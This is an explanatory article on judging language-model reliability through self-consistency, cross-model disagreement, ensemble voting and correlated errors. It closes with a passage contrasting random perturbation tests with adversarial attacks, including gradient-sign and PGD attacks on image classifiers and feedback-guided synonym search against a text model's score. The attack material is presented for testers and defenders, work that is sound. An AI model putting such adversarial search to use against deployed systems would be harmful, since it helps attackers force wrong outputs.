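To catch errors that a model repeats consistently, Hamidieh and colleagues add cross-model disagreement to self-consistency. Let *r*₁ to *rₙ* be the answers of the model under test, and let *rₖ*⁽*ⁱ*⁾ be answer *k* from comparison model *i*, with *m* comparison models in all. If *s* is the similarity of two answers, then

aleatoric uncertainty = 1 − (1/*n*²) Σ*ⱼ* Σ*ₖ* *s*(*rⱼ*, *rₖ*)

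total uncertainty = 1 − (1/*m*) Σ*ᵢ* (1/*n*²) Σ*ⱼ* Σ*ₖ* *s*(*rⱼ*, *rₖ*⁽*ⁱ*⁾)

epistemic uncertainty = total uncertainty − aleatoric uncertainty

For simplicity, let *s* be 1 when two answers have the same meaning and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model under test always names Bean, one of four comparison models always names Bean, and the other three always name Conrad. The aleatoric uncertainty is 0. The average similarity to the comparison models is 0.25, so the total uncertainty is 0.75, and all of it is epistemic. If all four comparison models always named Bean, the total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties would all be 0.

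The total is therefore the average difference between the model's answers and those of the comparison models. The evaluator needs the model's self-consistency only to divide the total into its two parts. Unlike mutual information, the epistemic part can be negative. If a model names Conrad 60% of the time and Bean 40%, and the comparison models always name Conrad, two of the model's own answers match 52% of the time, but its answers match the others' 60% of the time. Its epistemic uncertainty is −0.08, so the figure is better for ranking answers than for measuring an amount of uncertainty.

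The main experiment tested five small models, from Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, on ten tasks with 100 prompts each. Both methods used ten answers per question, either all from one model or two from each of the five. The researchers measured similarity with an embedding model, and a larger Llama model judged which answers were correct. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the five models.

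| Task | Ten answers from one model | Two answers from each of five models | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| WMT16 (German-to-English translation) | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| XSum (news summaries) | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| NQ-open (questions from web searches) | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
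| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| AmbigQA (partly ambiguous questions) | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| QASPER (questions about scientific papers) | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.02 |

The HotpotQA result is the most convincing of the large gains, because each model got 29 to 42 of the 100 questions wrong. On CoQA and translation, each model made only three to nine mistakes, so one or two answers could change the score considerably. The translation figures here are averages of the model-by-model results. In another table in the paper's appendix, both methods score below 0.4 on translation, which would be worse than guessing.

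Drawing more answers from one model still gave lower scores than combining answers from different models. On TriviaQA, one answer from each of the five models gave scores of 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the model under test, while 20 answers from that model alone gave 0.71 to 0.84. This would be expected if many of the model's mistakes were consistent, since extra samples would repeat them.

For someone deciding which answers to trust, the improvement is smaller than the AUROC suggests. The models were right on about 63% of the HotpotQA questions. If they declined to answer the 20% with the highest uncertainty, accuracy on the rest rose to 66% using self-consistency and to 69% using total uncertainty. On TruthfulQA, filtering by total uncertainty slightly lowered accuracy, from 74% to 73%.

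Hamidieh and colleagues also tested two older commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The comparison raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude's score was still not far above the 0.5 that guessing would give.

### When disagreement is not a sign of error

The method works best when a question has one correct answer that models phrase in similar ways. Two good summaries of a news story can emphasise different facts, and a TruthfulQA question can have several acceptable answers, so two models may disagree even when both are right. GSM8K problems have a single numerical answer, but the models wrote out their reasoning, and an embedding of the whole solution may reflect its style more than its final number. Comparing only the final numbers would probably work better.

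The measure of similarity matters on factual questions too. When the researchers replaced the embeddings with a model that judges entailment, total uncertainty became a better guide on TriviaQA for all five models. Its AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.89 for Mistral 7B. Self-consistency scores barely changed.

Total uncertainty can also mislead when the model under test is better than its peers, because its correct answers get high uncertainty scores when the other models are wrong. Total uncertainty beat self-consistency in 42 of the 50 combinations of model and task, but five of the eight exceptions were for Llama 3.1 8B. On GSM8K, Llama was the most accurate model, at 69%, and its AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.63.

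Surprisingly, epistemic uncertainty was a better guide to correctness across the datasets when the models tended to get the same questions right (a correlation of 0.72) than when they succeeded on different questions. This is partly because models that succeed on the same questions agree when they are right and give different answers when they are wrong. Models with different strengths also disagree about many correct answers.

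The comparison models should therefore be about as capable as the model under test, but not so similar that they make the same mistakes. When Hamidieh and colleagues used copies of a single model with random noise added to the weights, the gains were generally smaller than with models from different developers. Kimia Hamidieh, the lead author, says in MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* that the team tried many more complex approaches, but choosing models trained by different companies worked best. Most of the benefit came from the first few models added, with the largest gains typically between two and three models in total.

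### Programs that behave alike

Deciding which answers count as the same is easier when they are computer programs, because an evaluator can run them. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, put two programs in the same group if they produce identical outputs on a set of test inputs. They then average the models' probabilities for each group and calculate the entropy of the resulting distribution. This applies the entropy formula above to meanings, so the result splits into the models' average semantic entropy and the disagreement between them.

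In one of their examples, the task was to read a list backwards and count the steps needed to collect certain numbers. Qwen3 8B wrote three programs that looked different but contained the same mistake, so its semantic entropy was zero. GLM4 9B, from another developer, made a different mistake. If each model's programs all behave alike, the entropy across both models is 0.69, which correctly indicates a problem even though neither model wrote a correct program.

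Such repeated mistakes were common. Wei and colleagues looked at easy programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench for which at least three of six programs were wrong. When Qwen3 8B wrote all six, at least five had the same wrong behaviour on 49% of these problems. The figure was 31% for GLM4 9B and 6% when each model wrote three of the programs.

In the main test, the researchers calculated the correlation between uncertainty and the share of hidden tests that the programs passed. A good measure has a strongly negative correlation. Each score below is based on 12 programs per problem, with six from each model in a pair.

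| First model | Second model | First alone | Second alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B | −0.674 | −0.737 | −0.740 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-Coder 30B | −0.596 | −0.668 | −0.712 |
| Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 8B | −0.686 | −0.674 | −0.704 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | Qwen3 8B | −0.668 | −0.674 | −0.699 |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | −0.669 | −0.596 | −0.675 |
| Qwen3-Coder 485B | gpt-oss-120b | −0.630 | −0.669 | −0.664 |

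Wei and colleagues compare each pair with its first model and conclude that pairing models from different families helps most. The benefit looks smaller when each pair is also compared with its second model. Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B together scored much better than Qwen3 8B alone, but GLM4 9B alone did almost as well as the pair. When the two largest models were paired, the pair's score fell between their individual scores. The comparison isn't exact, because a pair's score is based on a mixture of both models' programs, but it suggests that part of the apparent gain comes from adding a model whose own uncertainty is more informative.

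The benefit was clearer when the researchers used the scores to accept or reject programs. At a threshold that let through 5% of the wrong programs, adding a second model raised the share of correct programs accepted from 40% to 72% for Qwen3 8B, from 18% to 49% for Qwen3-Coder 30B, and from 41% to 60% for gpt-oss-20b. The abstract claims a 53.4% improvement in accuracy, which is a relative gain in the best of the three cases, where the share of correct decisions to accept or reject rose from 41% to 63% at a looser threshold.

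Agreement can also save computation. Wei and colleagues built a system in which two smaller models attempt each problem first. The system accepts their solution if enough of their programs pass the public tests and behave alike, and otherwise sends the problem to Qwen3-Coder 485B. It solved 86.1% of the problems with 65% less computation than the best method that used only the large model, which solved 87.7%. When a single model handled the first stage, the system accepted solutions to 77% of problems at that stage instead of 70%, but 87% of those solutions were correct instead of 92%.

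Grouping the programs by whether one's text entails another's, as one might group ordinary sentences, gave a much weaker guide to correctness than running them and grouping them by their outputs. However, a language model generated the test inputs, so two programs that differ only on an input it did not include will count as the same.

### Reading what the members disagree about

The measures so far use only the amount of disagreement. If three members out of five choose the same answer, the vote is the same whether the other two made an arithmetic slip or noticed something important. *DISCOUQ* (Jiang, 2026) tests whether the content of the disagreement helps predict whether the majority is right.

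All five members in the main experiment were Qwen3.5 27B with different instructions, such as to reason analytically, argue against the obvious answer or check each step. This ensemble has one set of weights and five prompts, so it varies the input as much as the source. When the members disagreed, the same model read their reasoning and rated six features:

- how far the two sides relied on the same evidence
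- how much new information the minority introduced
- how strong the minority's argument was
- how confident the majority sounded
- how complex the reasoning was
- whether the two sides diverged early, midway or only at the end

A simple statistical model then combined these ratings with the vote to estimate the probability that the majority was right. Across 2,750 yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks, its estimates had an average AUROC of 0.802, compared with 0.770 for counting votes. Asking the model to read all five replies and give its own answer and confidence reached 0.791. Jiang's probabilities differed from the actual success rate by 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.4 for vote counting.

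The gain did not extend to ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark where vote counting did better. About 96% of the answers there were correct, which left few mistakes to learn from. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions need several steps of reasoning, the most useful rating was how confident the majority sounded. That rating depends on tone, so it may not transfer to a model that writes in a different style.

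Jiang then replaced two of the five Qwen members with Llama 3.1 8B. The members disagreed less often, but their disagreements were more informative. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC for counting votes rose from 0.798 to 0.881, above the 0.867 from analysing the all-Qwen ensemble's reasoning. On StrategyQA, counting the mixed ensemble's votes reached only 0.675, below the 0.706 from analysing the all-Qwen ensemble's reasoning.

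The content analysis loses one of the main attractions of ensembles because its statistical model has to be trained on questions with known answers. These questions don't have to come from the benchmark being tested. Training on three benchmarks and testing on the fourth gave the same average AUROC of 0.802. On about 41% of the questions, all five members gave the same answer, so there was no disagreement to analyse.

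## When the members of an ensemble make the same mistakes

A vote among several members beats a single answer if their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose five members each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is right when at least three of them are, which has a probability of

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.942

The vote is therefore right 94% of the time, and with 15 such members it would be right 99.6% of the time. But if the five members are copies of one another, they are all right or all wrong on every question, so the vote is right only 80% of the time, no matter how many copies are added.

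### The effective number of members

Most real ensembles fall between these extremes. Suppose each of *M* members is right with probability *p*, and any two have an error correlation of *r*, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together. Scoring a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, each member's score has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and each of the *M*(*M* − 1) ordered pairs has covariance *rp*(1 − *p*). The share of members that are right then has variance

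(1/*M*²) × [*Mp*(1 − *p*) + *M*(*M* − 1)*rp*(1 − *p*)] = *p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*M* − 1)*r*)/*M*

With *N* independent members, the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. As *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains, setting the two equal gives the number of independent members that would produce the same variance:

effective number = *M*/(1 + (*M* − 1)*r*)

Ten members with *r* = 0.5 have an effective number of 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more members barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 here. The same formula applies to votes over altered copies of one question.

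The formula compares variances, so it doesn't determine how accurate the vote is. Two ensembles of five members can have the same member accuracy of 80% and the same *r* of 0.375, which gives an effective number of exactly 2, and still differ in how often the vote is right. In one ensemble, all five members share a single answer on a random 37.5% of questions and answer independently on the rest, and the vote is right 89% of the time. In the other, all five members are always right on the same 60% of questions, and each guesses independently between two answers on the rest. That vote is right only 80% of the time, because the majority of five random guesses is right no more often than a single guess.

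Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated the errors were among nine models from seven developers. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli took the most common choice of 100 people as the correct answer. The average error correlation was 0.39, which gives an effective number of 2.18 independent models. All nine models gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would almost never all give the same wrong answer.

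The vote was right on 72% of the questions, compared with about 94% in a simulation where the models made their usual kinds of mistakes independently. The simulation allowed for some questions being harder than others, measured by how much the 100 people disagreed, but this explained only 6.8% of the gap. Questions can be hard for models without dividing people, so difficulty probably explains more than that. Kohli also deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed. If 45 people chose one answer and 40 chose another, a model that gives the second answer is counted as wrong, though the mistake is slight.

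### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong, which a correlation between right and wrong marks doesn't show. It used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average across pairs of models, compared with 33% if models chose among the three wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

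To find out which pairs matched most, the researchers used a regression, which finds the weights that best predict one quantity from several others. Each pair of models was one observation. In simplified form, the prediction was

agreement = *b*₀ + *b*₁(same company) + *b*₂(same architecture) + *b*₃*a*₁ + *b*₄*a*₂ + *b*₅*a*₁*a*₂

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the two models' accuracies, in standard deviations above or below the average. "Same company" and "same architecture" are 1 for yes and 0 for no, so their weights show how much more often such pairs agree when the other quantities are equal. On Hugging Face, sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture added 7.6. On Helm, where the researchers lacked consistent data on architecture, sharing a company added 2.2 points.

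The product *a*₁*a*₂ lets the effect of one model's accuracy depend on the other's. The published weights give these predictions for pairs that share neither a company nor an architecture and are average in other respects:

| Accuracy of the two models | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Both one standard deviation above average | 74% | 45% |
| Both average | 60% | 40% |
| One above and one below | 58% | 38% |
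| Both one standard deviation below average | 52% | 39% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that more accurate models have more correlated errors. This is clear on Helm, but the differences are smaller on Hugging Face, where two weak models agree slightly more than a strong one and a weak one. Similar accuracy therefore seems to matter as well as high accuracy. The regression explained 61% of the variation between pairs on Helm and 34% on Hugging Face. The stated margins of error are probably too narrow, because pairs that share a model are not independent observations.

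A regression can't show why accurate models agree. One of several likely causes is shared origins, which may not be public. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between the two models.

Another cause is the answer options themselves. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) asked GPT-4o nine reading questions 1,200 times each, without the passages they referred to. On three of the questions, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. When Bradley removed the question too and left only the list of answers, GPT-4o's choices were still far from evenly spread. If some wrong options look more plausible than others, models with nothing else in common may choose them.

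Models may also appear to make the same mistake because the test itself is wrong. Bradley examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer and it was marked wrong. In six of the seven, either the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such questions are rare, but they make up a larger share of the apparent mistakes as models improve. This may partly explain why accurate models seem to make the same mistakes.

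### When a model repeats its own mistake

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined whether self-consistency is a good sign that an answer is correct. Fifty-three people on a graduate course collected 265,000 replies from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, asking each question 50 times at temperature 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

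Ding took the most common of the 50 replies as the model's answer and measured self-consistency as the share of replies that matched that answer. The table gives the results for GPQA.

| Model | Results with self-consistency of at least 80% | Wrong, all results | Wrong, results with self-consistency of at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 48% | 36% |
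| GPT-4.1 mini, with step-by-step reasoning | 59% | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 52% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 was the most self-consistent of the three, but its agreement barely predicted whether an answer was correct. Answers it gave in at least 40 of the 50 replies were wrong 48% of the time, compared with 52% for all its answers. GPT-4.1 mini without reasoning was tested on the same questions, so easier questions can't explain why agreement was more informative for the smaller model.

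The rank correlation between self-consistency and correctness was 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME and 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA. The generally higher correlations on AIME make sense because guesses rarely match when there are a thousand possible answers.

Many of GPT-4.1's mistakes also recurred when different people wrote the prompts. On 28% of the GPQA questions, it was confidently wrong for everyone who tried them, though often only two or three people had tried a given question. Ding also notes that a few of the questions appear to be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key.

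Ding then gave 48 of the questions to three Claude models from Anthropic, ten times each. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% self-consistency on 88% of them, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, only 20% of the answers with that level of self-consistency were wrong. Opus 4.7 was the most self-consistent of the three, but, as with GPT-4.1, its consistent answers were not the most often correct.

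To see whether mistakes recurred across developers, Ding compared Claude's answers with GPT-4.1's on 46 of these questions.

| Claude model | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The last column adjusts for each model choosing some letters more often than others. The matches with Haiku and Sonnet are too frequent to be explained by chance, but the result for Opus is not statistically significant. Both developers' models were highly self-consistent on the shared mistakes, so taking more samples or adding a second developer's model would have given little reason to suspect an error. The evidence is limited to at most 15 questions per model, but it is consistent with the much larger study by Kim and colleagues.

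### Fifteen models on Colombian law

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model in the ensemble. When 15 models answered 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90.5% right, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3% right (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, October 2026).

The researchers blame correlated errors, because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Correlation clearly matters, since a vote among 15 independent models of this quality would almost always be correct. But the models' accuracies also ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, and the vote weighted them equally. The vote was still more accurate than 11 of the 15 models and about ten points above the models' average of 74.6%. Someone who didn't know in advance which model was best might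 reasonably have preferred the vote to a model picked at random.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the researchers take to mean that the group "knows" the answers but that voting can't extract them. This claim is much too strong, because with four options per question, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

Some of the shared failures had little to do with the models' legal knowledge. Among the ten hardest questions, two relied on a government resolution that the prompt did not include, and one concerned a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data. Another had a faulty option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Even models from different developers will fail together on such questions, and adding more models to the ensemble won't provide a missing document.

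A vote can beat its best member even when the members' errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a method for labelling e-commerce data, used 21 combinations of models and prompts to judge the labels. Errors had an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The effective number of judges was only about 2.6, yet the panel was more accurate than every individual judge. Kohli's nine models had a similar effective number, but their vote roughly tied with the best model on one dataset and lost to it by 2.5 and 6.5 points on two others. A tester therefore can't decide between a vote and a single model from the effective number alone.

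### Letters and seeds that look like shared ignorance

*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) shows that the way a test is run can make several models fail the same group of questions, even if they don't all lack some piece of knowledge.

Ali looked for groups of questions whose answers are right or wrong together. The method calculates the correlation between every pair of questions, across models or across repeated runs of one model, and finds the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. A large eigenvalue means that the answers to many questions vary together. If *n* questions all have correlation κ with one another, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + (*n* − 1)κ, which is also the denominator of the effective-number formula. If the questions were unrelated, every eigenvalue would be 1 with unlimited data, but with *K* runs, chance can push the largest one up to about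 (1 + √(*n*/*K*))².

One cause of such groups is a shared random seed, the number that determines the software's random draws during sampling. Ali put 500 MMLU questions to Qwen2.5 7B 100 times. When every reply had its own seed, the largest eigenvalue was 2.56, within the chance limit of 2.74. When all the questions in a run shared a seed, it was 10.00, far above the limit of 2.69. The model itself was the same in both cases. But if the random numbers in a shared-seed run made the letter B more likely, they did so on every question, so Qwen did better where B was correct and worse elsewhere. Giving each reply its own seed prevents this.

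Another cause is a preference for one answer letter. Ali gave the same 500 questions to 24 open-weight models and compared the eigenvalues with those from simulations in which the models differed only in overall skill. One group of questions stood out, with an eigenvalue of 49.9, and its questions shared the same correct answer letter. Much of the effect came from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model that answered A 81% of the time, which made it look able to answer only the questions whose correct answer was A. Without that model, the eigenvalue fell to 35.0, which differences in skill could explain.

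Ali's remedy is to ask each question four times, moving every option along by one letter each time so that the correct answer appears once at each of A, B, C and D. A model that lacks the knowledge should fail the same questions in every ordering, but if it prefers a letter, its failures should depend on where the correct answer appears, as they did here.

The answer then counts as correct only if the model is right in all four orders. Suppose a model guesses A, B, C and D with fixed probabilities *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Its chance of guessing right all four times is *abcd*, which is at most 1/256, reached when all four probabilities are ¼. A model that guesses A 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly would be right on 90% of the questions whose answer is A in the usual order, but would pass the four-order test on only about one question in 30,000.

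Once Ali applied this rule, only a borderline effect remained, and it depended largely on two pairs of near-identical models, one of which was Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini. The models may still share gaps in their knowledge, because in simulations the method detected a second skill half as important as overall skill only about a fifth of the time. The rule removes only the letter preference that affects pure guesses, so an option's position may still affect the answer when a model is only partly guessing. Options such as "both A and B" have to be rewritten or left out, because moving them changes their meaning.

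The largest of Ali's models had 22 billion parameters, but the order of the options affects bigger models too. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 chose the same answer, whatever its new position, on only 56% of them, so part of its high self-consistency came from favoring certain positions. Ali did not test how much of the agreement that Kim and colleagues found comes from letter preferences.

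### Why disagreement can still flag errors

Ali's results are a reason for caution about methods that treat disagreement between models as a measure of missing knowledge, such as the one used by Hamidieh and colleagues. But disagreement can still be useful for finding errors even if it is a poor measure of what causes them.

If two models each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 4% of the questions and they agree on 68%, so an answer they agree on has a 6% chance of being wrong. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5 instead, both are wrong on 12% and they agree on 84%. An answer they agree on then has a 14% chance of being wrong, not much better than the 20% for either model alone.

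When the two models disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, whether or not their mistakes are correlated. A correlation of 0.5 reduces disagreements from 32% of questions to 16%. A tester who sends every disagreement to a human reviewer will therefore catch 80% of the first model's errors if the mistakes are independent, but 40% if the correlation is 0.5. Catching 40% is still useful, as long as nobody treats the remaining answers as verified.

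Ali's own data support this reply. Agreement with two larger models from other developers predicted whether Qwen2.5 7B was right better than self-consistency across 100 of its own samples did (AUROC 0.77 versus 0.65), with about 1/22 of the compute. The result held when the peers saw the options in a different order, so a shared preference for certain answer letters doesn't explain it. Agreement with the two peers also beat self-consistency for three of the four other models tested, all except Phi-3-mini.

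The choice of peers mattered, however. A typical pair from the 23 available had an average AUROC of 0.67, not significantly better than Qwen's own samples. The pair that did well was the largest models from two other families, and some of its advantage may come from those models being better at the questions.

### What to measure before trusting a vote

The most important quantities cannot be calculated from agreement alone, so a tester needs questions with known answers, preferably from the task the ensemble will be used for. The error correlation should be calculated from mistakes rather than from answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) compared the spread of yes votes from five models with the spread expected from independent models and obtained a correlation of about 0.52, or an effective number of 1.6 independent models. But only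 about 8% of the votes were yes, and some of the agreement will come from models correctly recognising the same few packages. Five perfect models would have a correlation of 1 by this method. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) avoids the problem by calculating the correlation separately for each group of items with the same true answer.

The tester should also compare the vote with the best single member. It is better to choose that member on one half of the sample and measure its accuracy on the other, because the top score on any set of questions is partly luck and would overstate the member's accuracy. The best member can also change with the task. In Kohli's study, it was Qwen3 32B on one dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another.

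Accuracy on unanimous answers should be reported separately, because people are most likely to accept those answers without checking. Kohli's 90.9% came from 290 correct answers and 29 wrong ones. If an ensemble gave very few unanimous answers, the sample would need to be larger. Reading the unanimous mistakes can also reveal a faulty answer key or a missing document. For multiple-choice questions, rotating the options shows how much of the agreement depends on their position.

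These measurements can guide the choice of members. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found an effective number of only about 2 for the right-or-wrong errors of 32 models, on the same kind of questions that Kohli used. They then started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two, which ranked between first and sixth, with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. The vote's accuracy still rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

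On 1,000 questions, a gain of 0.1 points is one question, so the improvement in accuracy is modest. The variety of the panel's errors increased much more, by 25–56% on a measure that compares the panel with a panel of independent human annotators. By that measure, the 32 models had an effective size of 4.2 to 6.5, two to three times the figure for right-or-wrong errors. An effective size is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester states which kind of error it describes.

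## Random changes compared with an attacker's search

Perturbation tests and adversarial attacks both alter an input without changing its correct answer. A tester draws the alterations from a distribution, such as typing errors at a fixed rate, regardless of which model is being tested. An attacker instead uses the model's response to each alteration to choose the next one.

The tester therefore measures average-case robustness, over a distribution of changes, while the attacker probes worst-case robustness, over a permitted set of changes. A random test estimates the average with a known margin of error. A successful attack proves that a harmful change exists, but a failed attack proves very little, because a better attack might have succeeded.

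### How far a chosen change moves a score

A simple classifier shows how large the gap can be. Suppose it labels greyscale pictures of 100 by 100 pixels. Its score is a weighted sum of the 10,000 brightness values, where every weight is either +1 or −1, and the label changes if the score falls by 1,000.

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and changing any pixel by one level raises or lowers the model's score by 1. A tester tosses a coin for each pixel to decide whether to make it one level brighter or darker. Most of the effects on the score cancel out. Each effect has a variance of 1, so their sum has a variance of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 100. An attacker who knows the model's weights also changes each pixel by one level, but always in the direction that lowers the score. The score then falls by 10,000, which is 100 times the typical random change.

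Suppose a score depends on *d* inputs of equal weight *w*, and each input is moved by an amount η. An attacker who chooses the direction of each move can change the score by *dw*η, while random moves typically change it by √*d* *w*η. The attacker's change is √*d* times as large, so the ratio grows with the number of inputs.

The attacker in this example can change the label by altering just 1,000 of the 10,000 pixels by one level. For a random change of one level per pixel to do the same, its effect would have to be ten standard deviations from the average, which happens about once in 10²³ tries. A tester trying a million pictures a second would probably wait billions of years to see it.

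*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) finds the same scaling for linear classifiers. To change the label, random noise has to be about √*d* times as large as the smallest change that would do so. The result assumes that the weights are random, and some such condition is needed when the change to each pixel is limited separately. If a single pixel carried nearly all the weight, an attacker could do little more than move that pixel, and random noise would move it in the right direction half the time.

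*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the comparison to nonlinear classifiers and to an intermediate case, semi-random noise, in which the attacker can search only within a random subset of directions. In the linear case, an attacker limited to *m* random directions can move the score about √*m* times as far as a typical random change, so searching just 100 directions out of 10,000 gives a tenfold advantage.

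Text has no brightness levels, so √*d* has no exact counterpart there, but an attacker can still use feedback to guide a search. Suppose 15 words in a question each have two acceptable synonyms. That gives 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, possible wordings. If each choice of word raises or lowers the model's score for the correct answer by a fixed amount, an attacker who can see the score can find the worst wording by testing the original and each of the 30 synonyms once. A tester who draws wordings at random has about a one-in-14-million chance of hitting it on each draw. Real words interact, so the attacker would rarely find the worst wording in so few tests, but would still usually do much better than the random tester.

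### What a clean run of random variants rules out

Suppose a model gives the right answer to 300 random variants. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For *n* variants without a failure, this upper limit is approximately 3/*n*.

The bound applies only to the distribution that produced the variants. If the 300 variants consisted of 30 from each of ten families, the bound for any one family would be almost 10%, and a family that the tester left out would have no bound.

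A model with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass this test 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰). An ordinary user may tolerate one bad answer in a thousand, but an attacker may need only one bad answer. With 5,000 independent tries at the same failure rate, the attacker has a 99% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰). This calculation assumes the least capable kind of attacker, one who learns nothing from the replies.

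### Attacks that follow the gradient

Image classifiers aren't linear, but over a small enough region they are nearly so. An attacker can therefore use the gradient, here the rate at which the model's loss (a measure of how wrong its output is) changes with each pixel. The procedure that computes gradients during training can compute them for the pixels of a picture too. The simplest attack then takes one step:

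*x*′ = *x* + ε sign(∇*L*(*x*))

where *x* is the picture, *L* is the loss and ε is the most that any pixel value may change. This is the attack on the linear classifier again, with the gradient in place of the weights. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps. It recalculates the gradient after each one and pulls the picture back whenever a pixel goes past the limit.

A successful attack gives an upper limit on the size of the smallest harmful change, since a smaller one may exist. A defender would much rather have a lower limit, a size below which no change can succeed. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed a score called CLEVER that estimates this lower limit from random samples.

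CLEVER starts from the margin *g*(*x*), the model's score for its chosen class minus its score for a rival class. The label switches to the rival when *g* falls to zero. If *g* never changes by more than *L* for each unit of change in the picture (*L* here being a slope, no longer the loss), a change of size ‖δ‖ can lower it by at most *L*‖δ‖. The switch therefore needs

‖δ‖ ≥ *g*(*x*)/*L*

With a margin of 6 and a steepest slope *L* of 12, no change smaller than 0.5 can change the model's answer. The guarantee holds if *L* is right, but finding the steepest slope anywhere near a picture with thousands of pixels is itself a hard search.

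Weng and colleagues estimate *L* instead. They pick 1,024 random points around the picture, compute the size of the gradient at each and keep the largest. They do this 500 times and fit the 500 maxima with a reverse Weibull distribution, a curve from extreme value theory that has a finite upper end. That upper end is their estimate of *L*. This is like estimating the highest possible flood from 500 yearly maxima. The method needs 512,000 gradients for each picture and rival class.

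They compared the scores with the results of a strong attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner on three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. The attack tried to make the classifiers give a randomly chosen wrong label on 100 pictures.

| Classifier | Average size of successful attack | Average CLEVER score | Pictures where the score exceeded the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
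| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 2% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 2% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 23% |

In every row, the average estimated lower limit is below the average size of the attack, as it should be. But for 23% of the pictures given to Inception-v3, an attack succeeded with a smaller change than CLEVER's estimated minimum. Weng and colleagues note that the gaps were fairly small in these cases. The score is therefore a reasonable estimate, but not a guarantee.

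### When the gradient misleads

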